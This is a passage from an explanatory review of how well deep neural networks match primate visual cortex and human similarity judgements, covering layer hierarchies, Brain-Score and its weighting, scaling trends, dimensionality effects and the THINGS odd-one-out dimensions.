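The lateral occipital complex is a region that responds to objects and lies further along the ventral stream than V4. The network layer that best predicts brain activity gets steadily deeper from V1 to this region. Güçlü and van Gerven later found the same order in a second participant.

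They also used the models in reverse, to identify which image the person had been viewing. They picked the right image out of 120 in 98 per cent of cases using voxels from V1 and V2, and in 55 per cent using voxels from V4 and the lateral occipital complex. With the later areas, the wrong choices were usually images with a similar meaning but a different layout. One would expect this if those areas carry more information about what is in a picture and less about exactly where its edges lie.

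The correspondence has held up with much newer networks. Raugel and colleagues tested DINOv3, a transformer that learns from photographs without labels, against fMRI recordings from eight people. The further a region lay from V1, the later the layer that predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.38. The trend is real but loose, since distance accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the best layer. Distance from V1 is also a crude stand-in for a region's place in the chain. The match was tighter for timing. In recordings of the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, later layers best predicted later responses. The paper gives this correlation as 0.96 in one place and 0.84 in another.

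*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* provides evidence that the match between later layers and later visual areas depends on what a network has learned, not just on how it is built. The architecture alone might have produced the match, because in both a convolutional network and the ventral stream, each stage responds to a larger part of the image than the one before. In most of the trained networks the paper covers, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the layer that best predicted V1. But in a network with the same architecture and random weights, the same layer was best for both areas. This was also true of networks trained on some simpler tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaw puzzles, so learning just any task is not enough to produce the ordering.

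*Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* used a different kind of test and did not find the ordering. It translated human fMRI activity into activations of the network VGG-16, inserted these at a chosen layer and let the remaining layers classify the image. Classification was most accurate when the activity entered at a late layer, whichever brain area it came from, even V1. The test's design may partly explain this, because activity inserted late passes through fewer layers where translation errors can build up. Still, the result weakens the claim that each layer does the job of one brain area. It is safer to conclude that features become more complex in roughly the same order in both systems.

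### What the fitted map can hide

Some kind of map is needed because units and neurons do not correspond one to one. A good reason to keep the map linear is that a flexible enough non-linear map could learn to recognise objects by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Even a linear map has a great deal of freedom. Suppose an IT neuron responds to rounded outlines, and a network recognises animals by the texture of their fur. The network's activations also weakly encode roundness, but its later layers never use it. Given enough training images, the regression can put a large weight on roundness and none on texture, and the score would still be close to the ceiling. The network could also have thousands of features with no counterpart in the brain without lowering its score, which is why some researchers now also try to predict the network from the brain.

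An encoding score is therefore evidence of shared information, not of shared similarity or shared use.

### Do more dimensions mean better scores?

If the map can choose among a network's features, a network with more kinds of features gives it more to choose from. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, investigated whether this affects real scores. They used a quantity called effective dimensionality, which measures over how many directions a layer's activity is spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the layer's principal directions, it is

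(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three units whose activity varies equally in every direction have an effective dimensionality of 3. If all the variance lies along one line, the effective dimensionality is 1. If one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and another has 10 per cent, it is about 1.2, so weak directions add little.

A layer with an effective dimensionality of 1 can explain at most one dimension of the brain's response, and only if its single direction is the right one. A layer with hundreds of directions has a much better chance of containing a useful mixture, even if nothing in its training pushed it towards the brain's features. Elmoznino and Bonner tested 568 convolutional layers from networks with different tasks and training images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict responses to new images better, in both macaque IT and human fMRI. Depth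 and the number of parameters did not account for the trend, and neither did overfitting, which would have lowered the scores on new images.

A more favourable interpretation is that good visual systems may all have a wide range of features, since the same high-dimensional layers were also better at learning new categories of objects. Either way, a network can score higher by having more varied features, as well as by having features that closely resemble the brain's.

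Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out mathematically how these two influences combine. Each principal direction i of a layer has a strength λᵢ. It also has an alignment Wᵢ, the share of the brain response's variance that lies along that direction. After training on p images, the expected prediction error, as a fraction of the total, is the sum over all directions of

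Wᵢ × κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²].

Here κ acts as an effective penalty, equal to the chosen α plus an amount that depends on the strengths of all the directions. The correction γ also depends on the strengths, and neither κ nor γ depends on the alignments. Strong directions have a large pλᵢ, so their errors shrink quickly as images are added. Errors along weak directions remain until p is very large.

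Two hypothetical networks show how much alignment can matter. Both have a strong direction with pλ = 9κ and a weak one with pλ = κ. If we leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is the same for both networks, 1 per cent of the error remains along the strong direction and 25 per cent along the weak one. In network A, 80 per cent of the brain's variance lies along the strong direction and 20 per cent along the weak one, so the error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058. In network B the shares are reversed, and the error is 0.202. B's error is about three and a half times as large as A's, even though the two networks have the same effective dimensionality.

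Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using recordings from macaque visual areas. It matched the measured errors almost perfectly for V4 and IT and very closely for V1 and V2. The researchers then took the layers of a trained and an untrained ResNet50, paired the strengths from each version with the alignments from the other, and calculated the error for IT. The error was low whenever the alignments came from the trained network, regardless of which version the strengths came from. Training improves these predictions mainly by lining up the network's directions with the brain's, which is more encouraging than a mere increase in variety would have been.

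Canatar and colleagues also found that effective dimensionality did not correlate well with prediction error, which contradicts Elmoznino and Bonner. The choice of networks and features may explain the conflict. Elmoznino and Bonner compared mostly networks of similar design and averaged each feature over all positions in the image before measuring dimensionality. The relationship was weaker when they skipped the averaging. Canatar and colleagues kept every position separate and included transformers and recurrent networks. It is therefore too strong to say that scores rise with dimensionality in general. Strength and alignment both affect the score, and how much each contributed can't be worked out from a single score.

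According to the formula, weak directions contribute only when there are many training images, so two networks can swap places in a ranking just because the experimenter collected more data.

### Equal scores, different predictions

An area's response to an image is a pattern over many voxels, which can vary in many ways. Two networks could predict the area equally well on average but capture different parts of that variation. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for such differences.

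The researchers used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. For each person and brain area, they split the repeated responses to each photograph into two groups, averaged each group, and predicted one set of averages from the other. They did this for 20 random splits. Directions of variation that recurred across the predictions belong to the reproducible part of the response, because noise should mostly differ between splits. The researchers found few such directions, and the leading three carried 88.6 per cent of the total weight.

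Next they predicted the same responses from a network and measured how well the predicted patterns covered each reproducible direction. A direction scores 1 if it lies entirely within the space of predicted patterns and 0 if it is at right angles to that space. The "recovery profile" shows the average score for the leading direction, the leading two, and so on up to ten, giving more weight to more reproducible directions.

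The comparison used four network designs, each in a trained version and one with random weights. Across eight people, two hemispheres and seven subdivisions of V1 to V4, this gave 448 pairs of trained and random networks. Prediction accuracies were clearly different in most pairs, but in 29 they were within 0.01 of each other. In those 29 pairs, accuracy differed by only 0.0024 on average, but the trained network's mean coverage was higher by 0.149.

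To judge whether that is a lot, Nakamura and colleagues made the same predictions from other people's brains. When two brains predicted about equally well, their mean coverage differed by less than 0.035 in nine cases out of ten. The difference was larger than 0.035 in 23 of the 29 pairs of trained and random networks, and in 21 of those 23 the trained network covered more.

A trained network and an untrained one can score the same on prediction accuracy. This happened in only 6 per cent of the pairs, and in those cases the finer measure usually favoured the trained network. Coverage is also limited, because the predicted patterns may include a direction even though the predictions along it are poor. The study stopped at V4, so it does not show whether similar ties occur in IT, where most of the evidence about object categories comes from.

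### From prediction to mechanism

Many researchers want to conclude that a network which predicts the brain also works like the brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this is a logical mistake. Everyone can accept that if a model does what the brain does, it will predict the brain. Researchers then observe that a model predicts the brain and conclude that it does what the brain does, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like reasoning that if it rained, the street is wet, and that because the street is wet, it must have rained, when a street-cleaning lorry could have wet it.

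A network can predict brain activity without working the way the brain does, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A table compiled from old harbour records may forecast high tide about as well as a calculation from the positions of the Moon and Sun, but only the calculation is based on gravity. Neuroscientists already accept that brains and models can differ in this way, so they can't treat good prediction as proof of a shared mechanism.

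The argument is missing the premise that if a model predicts the brain, it does what the brain does. Guest and Martin point out that anyone who adds this premise must also accept its logical equivalent, that a model which does not do what the brain does will not predict it. Hardly anyone believes that. Networks that do things no brain can do, such as storing enormous amounts of text word for word, still predict brain responses. Guest and Martin recommend that researchers instead start by saying which mechanism they think is responsible, then build a model that has it, and only then test the model's predictions.

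Failed predictions support firmer conclusions than successful ones. If any model that does what inferior temporal (IT) cortex does must also predict IT responses, then a model that leaves half the explainable variance unexplained does not do everything IT does. Even this inference needs some care, because the poor prediction may come from the linear map or from too few training images.

The argument is correct about deductive proof, but scientists rarely have proofs. A successful prediction can make a shared mechanism more likely without establishing it, just as a wet street makes rain more likely. How much more likely depends on how often networks with a different mechanism would predict brain activity just as well.

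Here is an illustrative calculation, with numbers invented for the purpose. Before the test, we give a network a 10 per cent chance of sharing some mechanism with the brain. If it does, it has a 90 per cent chance of a high score. Suppose that only 5 per cent of networks without the mechanism score that high. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a high score is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

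If 60 per cent of the networks without the mechanism score that high, the 0.05 becomes 0.6, and the probability that a high-scoring network has the mechanism falls to 0.14, hardly more than before the test. If 90 per cent do, a high score doesn't change the probability.

How strongly a high score supports a network depends on the alternatives being considered. Networks with random weights usually predict brain activity less well than trained ones. Raugel and colleagues found an average correlation across voxels of 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a network has learned something relevant to the brain's response. It is much weaker evidence about which trained network has the right mechanism, because networks of very different designs often score about the same. Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks and could not distinguish their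 scores after fitting weights to the networks' features.

Likewise, if none of the test photographs shows a glass copy of a diamond, a high score does not change the probability that the network can tell the copy from a real diamond.

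## Do better AI models look more like the brain?

Training a network to recognise objects makes it a better predictor of IT, but a very capable network may not match the brain better than a moderately capable one. This matters for oversight because the most capable systems are the ones people most need to understand. If the match kept improving with capability, ontology mismatch might shrink as AI advanced. If it levelled off or reversed, good results from older networks would offer little reassurance about newer ones. To measure the trend, researchers need to score many networks on the same recordings in the same way.

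### How Brain-Score is built

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard for networks that recognise objects. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, set it up as a collection of tests, each with its own images, data and scoring rule. Anyone can submit a network. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe five of the tests:

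| Test | Images | Data |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 315 textures | 102 neurons |
| V2 | 315 textures | 103 neurons |
| V4 | 2,560 pictures of objects | 88 electrodes |
| IT | 2,560 pictures of objects | 168 electrodes |
| Behaviour | 240 pictures of objects | primates' choices |

Each test for a brain area fits a linear encoding model on 90 per cent of the images, scores it by correlation on the other 10 per cent, and repeats this ten times. For the behavioural test, a simple classifier learns to name objects from the network's activations, and the score reflects whether it mixes up the same objects that primates do. Every score is a fraction of its noise ceiling.

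The overall Brain-Score is the plain average of a neural score and a behavioural score. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) showed that behaviour has much more influence on this average, because behavioural scores vary much more from network to network. Suppose network A scores 0.50 on the neural tests and 0.40 on behaviour, while network B scores 0.40 and 0.60. B gets the higher overall score, 0.50 to 0.45, although it matches the brain less well. On the 2024 leaderboard, behavioural scores alone could account for 95 per cent of the variation in overall scores, and neural scores alone for 33 per cent. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. The top two networks overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural tests.

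### What the Natural Scenes Dataset and Algonauts add

Brain-Score's recordings come from macaques shown artificial images. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) describes the V1 and V2 images as synthetic textures shown to anaesthetised animals. The V4 and IT images are greyscale renderings of 64 object models on random backgrounds.

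The Natural Scenes Dataset, introduced earlier, contains fMRI recordings of eight people looking at ordinary photographs of whole scenes while doing a memory task. They saw more than 70,000 different images between them. All eight saw a shared set of 1,000, which researchers can use to test a model fitted on the rest. The photographs also have written captions, so researchers can compare language models with the brain too. However, the fMRI data are noisy. Gokce and colleagues estimate an average noise ceiling of 0.55, compared with 0.87 for Brain-Score's V4 and IT recordings.

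The Algonauts challenge is a recurring competition to predict human brain activity. According to Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, it covers responses across the whole brain. It started with still images and later moved to films, most recently with other inputs alongside the pictures. Entrants try to predict brain activity as accurately as they can, so a winning entry shows how much of the response is predictable. It doesn't necessarily show which kind of training makes a network resemble a brain without being fitted to brain data.

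### From a rising trend to a flat one

Most of these studies measure capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to have higher Brain-Scores. The relationship weakened at about 70 per cent accuracy, and some small networks had higher Brain-Scores than many of the most accurate networks.

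Seven years later, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported that the trend had reversed. More accurate networks predicted Brain-Score's IT recordings better up to about 70 per cent accuracy, where they explained roughly half the variance in neural responses. Beyond that point, scores fell as accuracy rose.

The same pattern appeared in recordings from the rear part of IT, made while macaques looked at different points in natural images. Of the hundreds of networks compared, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

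Their third test compared the networks with human judgements instead of brain data. Players of an online game highlighted the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The closest match captured about half the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks captured less. Some relied on background textures or even watermarks. A network that relies on a watermark lacks shared use, because it would fail on new photographs that a person would recognise.

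The decline is not inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, the match with IT improved.

A weakness of such comparisons is that published networks differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves while systematically varying their design, size and number of training images. They then fitted curves to the scores. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves are

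behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16).

Increasing the computation a hundredfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, raises the predicted behavioural score from 0.30 to 0.47. The predicted neural score rises from 0.39 to 0.44, and its upper limit is 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but it reaches 0.9 only at about 10³² operations, a trillion times as many as 10²⁰, so the prediction of perfect agreement is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

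Judging these networks only by their answers could mislead overseers about how brain-like the networks are internally. Their answers became steadily more like those of primates, while the match between their internal activity and the brain recordings almost stopped improving.

Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025), in *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)*, compared AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom, with the top networks on Brain-Score and with DINOv2, a large recent vision model. They used fMRI data from ten people who viewed 72 inanimate objects. AlexNet matched the brain at least as well as every other network they tested in all three regions they examined.

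Torres Diaz and Alvarez chose objects that made this a hard test, because a network had to capture finer distinctions than animate versus inanimate to score well. They also used RSA without reweighting, whereas many Brain-Score tests reweight a network's features. They note that on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which includes animals and people, AlexNet does not beat newer networks.

HMAX is an even older model, from 1999, whose designers built its features by hand. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026) compared it with modern networks on 515 images from the Natural Scenes Dataset. HMAX was the best model of V1 by RSA and statistically tied for best when units and voxels had to be matched one to one. The modern networks were better models of IT. This result has little bearing on concepts, because V1 mostly responds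 to edges, and Gokce and Schrimpf found that scaling up models improved their match to V1 less than to any other area tested. But it does show that models can improve at matching one visual area without improving at matching another.

### Evidence that the match still rises

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using CKA, a method related to RSA that involves no fitting. Among the vision models, ImageNet accuracy correlated with brain alignment (r = 0.53). Among the language models, a combined score on reasoning and knowledge tests correlated with brain alignment more strongly (r = 0.89).

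The language models received only captions of the photographs, such as one saying that a giraffe stands on a path surrounded by green vegetation. The result therefore means that better language models organise descriptions of scenes more like people's brains organise the scenes. This is more interesting for the question of shared concepts than another match on pictures, because the models can't use the colours or textures of an image. But many of the 36 models belong to a few families, and within a family the better models are usually also larger. The correlation can't show which of these differences made them more similar to the brain.

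The alignment scores were low, at about 0.02 to 0.09 for vision models and 0.03 to 0.22 for language models. Shen and colleagues interpret their data as showing diminishing returns, with alignment rising more slowly as performance improves, but their fitted curve for vision models, taken at face value, shows alignment rising faster as accuracy improves. The curve gives accuracy as 1.18 + 0.12 × ln(alignment), so each doubling of alignment goes with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy. Alignment is 0.02 at 71 per cent accuracy, 0.04 at 79 per cent and 0.08 at 88 per cent. A curve fitted to predict alignment from accuracy could look different.

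*Alignment between Brains and AI* also followed some models through training and found that brain alignment rose before performance did. The preprint suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater capability. The published version is more cautious. It uses a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one quantity help to forecast another, and finds that past alignment predicts later performance more reliably than past performance predicts later alignment. It calls brain-like representations an "early-emerging correlate of learning". This description is better because a network could learn general visual features early and the skills the benchmark tests later, without the first causing the second.

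Raugel and colleagues provide better evidence about causes, because they trained versions of a single network, DINOv3, and changed one thing at a time. Four versions were trained on the same 1.7 billion images but ranged from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Others differed in how long they were trained or on what type of image. Size, amount of training and type of image each affected how well the network matched the brain, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred images matched it best.

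Even here the gains slowed. The match reached half its final value after 2 per cent of the training. It emerged early in V1 and neighbouring areas and much later in prefrontal areas, which lie beyond the visual system. A study of early visual areas alone could therefore find that the match had levelled off while it was still improving elsewhere.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Brain data | Measure | Networks | Trend |
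|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Macaque IT | Linear prediction | Hundreds, some better than people | Rises, then falls |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Macaque V1 to IT | Linear prediction | Over 600, trained for the study | Rises, then flattens |
| Torres Diaz and Alvarez | Human fMRI, inanimate objects | RSA, not reweighted | AlexNet and recent leaders | No gain since 2012 |
| Shen and colleagues | Human fMRI, natural scenes | CKA | 594 vision models | Rises |

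The range of models can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues tested vision models with accuracies from about 60 to 90 per cent, many of them past the 70 per cent mark. If the reversal held for every kind of brain data, it should have appeared in their results.

The studies may conflict partly because they describe trends differently. Linsley and colleagues draw lines through the Brain-Score data that follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, while a correlation includes every network. Suppose networks below 75 per cent accuracy score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and those above it all score between 0.40 and 0.45. The correlation between accuracy and score will probably be positive, because none of the more accurate networks score poorly, even though the best score falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

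Some of the rise could also be an artefact of the measure. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that CKA can report similarity that isn't there, depending on how many features a model has relative to the number of images. More capable models often have more features, so this could inflate their scores unless the analysis corrects for it. Recording too few neurons causes the opposite error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compared two sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal, which should match perfectly on average, and found that standard CKA estimates were far too low.

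The datasets also use different images. Brain-Score's IT images have random backgrounds, so a network that uses the background to recognise an object gains nothing from doing so. In ordinary photographs, like those in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the background is informative, and human visual areas may respond to it as well. This might help to explain why newer networks do better on that dataset. It doesn't explain the reversal that Linsley and colleagues found with natural images, though those recordings came from only one part of macaque IT.

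The 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues comes closest to settling the question because it tested more than 600 networks with the same procedure on eight datasets from macaques and people. In all eight, the match between networks and brains levelled off with scale but did not decline. More accurate networks matched better in all 84 brain regions and sensor groups tested. Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and average match was still 0.67. The correlation was also stronger higher up the ventral stream. In one macaque dataset, it was 0.62 in V1 and 0.82 in IT.

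Most of those networks had trained on no more than 1.4 million images, so they provide little evidence about the most capable models. Another twelve networks, trained on up to 2.2 billion images, followed the same flattening curves. The general trends were the same with RSA and CKA as with linear prediction, though less clear.

There is good evidence that vision networks' similarity to the brain levels off as the networks improve, but only some datasets show that similarity declining. The remaining gap is also fairly stable. The network that Yamins and colleagues tested in 2014 explained about half of the explainable variance in IT. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, gives a similar figure and sees no sign that larger and more varied training sets will close the gap.

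### What kind of training matters

If capability alone doesn't make a network more like the brain, some feature of its training might. The network's design seems to matter less than one would expect. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks start out matching the brain better than transformers do, because each unit responds to one small patch of an image, much like a visual neuron. With enough training data, the difference mostly disappears. They estimate that additional computation is best used mostly for more training images, with less going to a bigger network.

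The content of the training images matters as well as their number. In a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2024), cited by Höfling and colleagues, networks with very different designs matched the brain about equally well, and the variety of training images was the most consistent influence. Gokce and Schrimpf similarly found that networks trained on images of places fell below the trend for networks trained on general collections such as ImageNet, and that training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each. The copy trained on everyday photographs matched the brain better than the copies trained on satellite images or microscope images of cells.

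In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether a network needs to learn to tell 1,000 classes apart to develop human-aligned representations. They ran the ImageNet photographs through an already trained network and found the direction along which its activations varied most. They split the photographs into two groups at the midpoint of that direction, then split them again along the next two directions to get eight groups. They then trained a new network from scratch to sort the photographs into these groups. The new labels carried at most three bits of information per image, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes.

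Networks trained on as few as eight groups matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream, as measured by RSA, at least as well as the same design trained on all 1,000 classes. RSA gives broad divisions a lot of weight, which could favour networks trained on broad groups. But these networks also did as well as the 1,000-class network when Mehta and Bonner fitted encoding models, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole result.

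The groups came from a network that had already learned finer distinctions, so some of its knowledge could have leaked into the labels. Mehta and Bonner therefore tried hand-made groups based on simple differences in meaning and saw a similar pattern. But the groups do have to be meaningful. Networks trained on groups formed from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect things like brightness and contrast, matched the brain less well than an untrained network.

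This weakens the idea that networks become brain-like because they get better at difficult recognition tasks. A network trained only to sort pictures into eight broad groups can resemble the brain as closely as one trained to tell dog breeds apart, so a high brain-similarity score is weak evidence that a network shares our finer concepts.

### What a leaderboard position means

All of these comparisons depend on the measure, and measures often disagree. Ahlert and colleagues examined 80 networks with complete results on Brain-Score and related tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated. When they combined the tests by averaging each network's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the official one.

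Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because V1 and IT do different jobs and a network could resemble one and not the other. The bigger problem is that different measures can rank networks differently even for the same brain area. HMAX's standing as a model of V1, for example, depends on the measure. Höfling and colleagues cite a study by Soni and colleagues that found such inconsistencies. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that CKA and Procrustes distance agreed better with networks' behaviour than linear prediction did. Brain-Score's neural tests rely on linear prediction, so this is a reason to be cautious about them.

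Scores also depend on how researchers fit the map from network to brain. In the 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues, the amount of brain data used for this fit affected scores more than anything else they varied. Replacing the usual linear map with a more flexible one shared between participants raised the average score on the Natural Scenes Dataset from 0.69 to 0.72. By comparison, retraining a network on brain recordings raised its average score across datasets from 0.529 to 0.535, and its ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. Two laboratories could easily report scores for the same network that differ by more than the gap between neighbours on a leaderboard.

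Many of those neighbours are effectively tied anyway. Höfling and colleagues scored 47 vision models on fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. They counted a model as equivalent to the leader if its average score fell within the range of uncertainty around the leader's. For most brain areas several models met that standard, including some with very different designs and training. (The best even predicted a person's brain about as well as other people's brains did, which raises questions about the test that a later section takes up.)

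A high rank on the neural part of a leaderboard therefore means that a linear map from the network predicted certain recordings well, for the pictures and animals in that test. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argue from a controlled experiment on Brain-Score's IT data that even accurate prediction is a poor measure of how closely a network matches IT. A large difference between networks across many datasets and measures, such as the one between trained and untrained networks in IT, is much better evidence than a difference of a few places on a leaderboard.

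A leaderboard helps least with the main question here, whether a network groups things as people do. Ahlert and colleagues included a test in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Across 42 networks, success at predicting these choices correlated more strongly with scores for V1 than with scores for IT. So the network that best predicts IT may not have the most human-like categories.

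## Do networks group objects by the same properties as people?

Brain recordings show which pictures evoke similar activity in a person, but not which similarities the person uses to sort things. People's judgements are closer to concepts, because people use concepts partly to group things. A simple way to collect these judgements is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes an easy case with a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where both people and vision models reliably pick the cake. With a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

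### From millions of choices to a few dozen properties

THINGS is a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices, made online by 12,340 people using one photograph of each object. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the one least like the other two. How alike two objects seem depends on the third. A dog and a cat seem much alike next to a truck, but less so next to a wolf. Varying the third picture over many trials gives an estimate of how alike two objects seem in general. The 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, so the choices cover less than 0.5 per cent of them.

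A statistical model fills the gaps. It gives each object a list of weights, none of them below zero, and each position in the list is a dimension. To find the similarity of objects i and j, the model multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results, which we can write as xᵢ·xⱼ. The probability that a person picks object k as the odd one out is then

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

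Here are some invented weights for the fox, the cat and the starfish:

| Object | Animal | Sea | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Starfish | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The similarities are 2.25 for fox and cat, 1.39 for fox and starfish, and 0.75 for cat and starfish. Their exponentials are 9.49, 4.01 and 2.12, so the model predicts that people will pick the starfish 61 per cent of the time and the cat 26 per cent of the time.

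Suppose a second system has the same three dimensions but doubles the weights for "orange". The similarity of fox and starfish rises to 3.31, and the cat becomes the odd one out with a probability of 70 per cent. The two systems group the animals differently because they give the same properties different weights.

To fit the model, a computer starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. If negative weights were allowed, all the objects could be rotated together around the origin without changing any similarity, so no set of axes would be better than another. Ruling out negative weights and favouring zeros produces dimensions on which most objects score zero. People can usually name such a dimension by looking at the pictures that score highest on it. The names therefore depend on the method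 as well as on the choices.

An earlier set of 1.46 million choices gave 49 dimensions, and the full set gave 66, close to what Hebart and colleagues had predicted from the smaller set. Some new dimensions came from splitting old ones. For example, one that had mixed plants with the colour green became two. The 66-dimension model correctly predicts about 64 per cent of new choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The noise ceiling is about 68 per cent, because people often disagree.

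### The same dimensions in visual cortex

These dimensions were derived only from people's choices, so they might have had no clear counterparts in the brain. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) looked for counterparts in fMRI recordings of three people who each viewed 8,740 photographs of 720 objects. They fitted an encoding model that predicted each voxel's response to a photograph from the photograph's values on the 66 dimensions.

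The dimensions predicted activity across much of visual cortex, and did so better than a model based on object categories. Many of the resulting maps matched known features of the brain. The "animal-related" dimension followed the known division between animate and inanimate things, and a "head-related" dimension was prominent in areas that respond to faces. Dimensions for visual patterns such as gratings mostly predicted activity in early visual areas.

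Contier and colleagues also suggest why some areas seem to specialise in one category. In their account, most of visual cortex responds to a mixture of many dimensions, while a face or place area responds to only a few. Specialised areas would then be an extreme case of how visual cortex is organised in general.

People had judged only one photograph of each object, so the researchers trained CLIP, a network that had learned from images paired with text, to estimate the dimensions for all the other photographs. Some of the success in predicting brain activity may therefore come from details that CLIP extracts from a photograph but that played no part in people's choices. The results still give good reason to think that the properties people use to compare objects also help to organise their visual cortex.

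### What an image network uses

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, put an image network through the same task. They used VGG-16, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each triplet, they took the activations in the last layer before the output, multiplied them unit by unit for each pair of pictures and added up the products. The pair with the highest total counted as the most alike, which made the third picture the odd one out. They simulated 20 million choices in this way and fitted the same kind of model to these and to the human choices. The network had 70 dimensions and people had 68. (The human number differs slightly from 66 because the fitting method was newer.)

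Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as "green", "round" and "food-related". Two experts, who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or a network, then rated each one as mainly visual, mainly semantic (concerning what a thing is or is for) or a mixture. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. A much larger share of VGG-16's dimensions were visual or mixed, and four other networks showed the same bias. The bias was weaker in CLIP, which suggests that learning from text along with images may reduce it.

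The similarity tables of VGG-16 and people correlated at 0.55, which by itself would suggest a moderately good match. Mahner and colleagues also paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. The correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually across the rest. Even good pairs could differ. The human "animal" dimension was consistently high for animals, but its counterpart in the network was very low for some animals and high for some cages, mesh and natural objects.

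The researchers had not found this problem with the usual tools for interpreting networks. They had mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to each dimension, generated new pictures to maximise it, and changed the colour, shape or background of existing ones. The results mostly supported the names people had given the dimensions. The researchers noticed the cages only when they looked for pictures that scored high on the network's dimension and low on the human one. Anyone who names part of a network after the pictures that activate it most strongly could make the same mistake.

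The researchers also tested which dimensions mattered for each choice by removing them one at a time and recalculating the probabilities. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions were usually the most important for people, while visual and mixed ones were more important for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions, even though the images were ordinary photographs that nobody had designed to produce this result.

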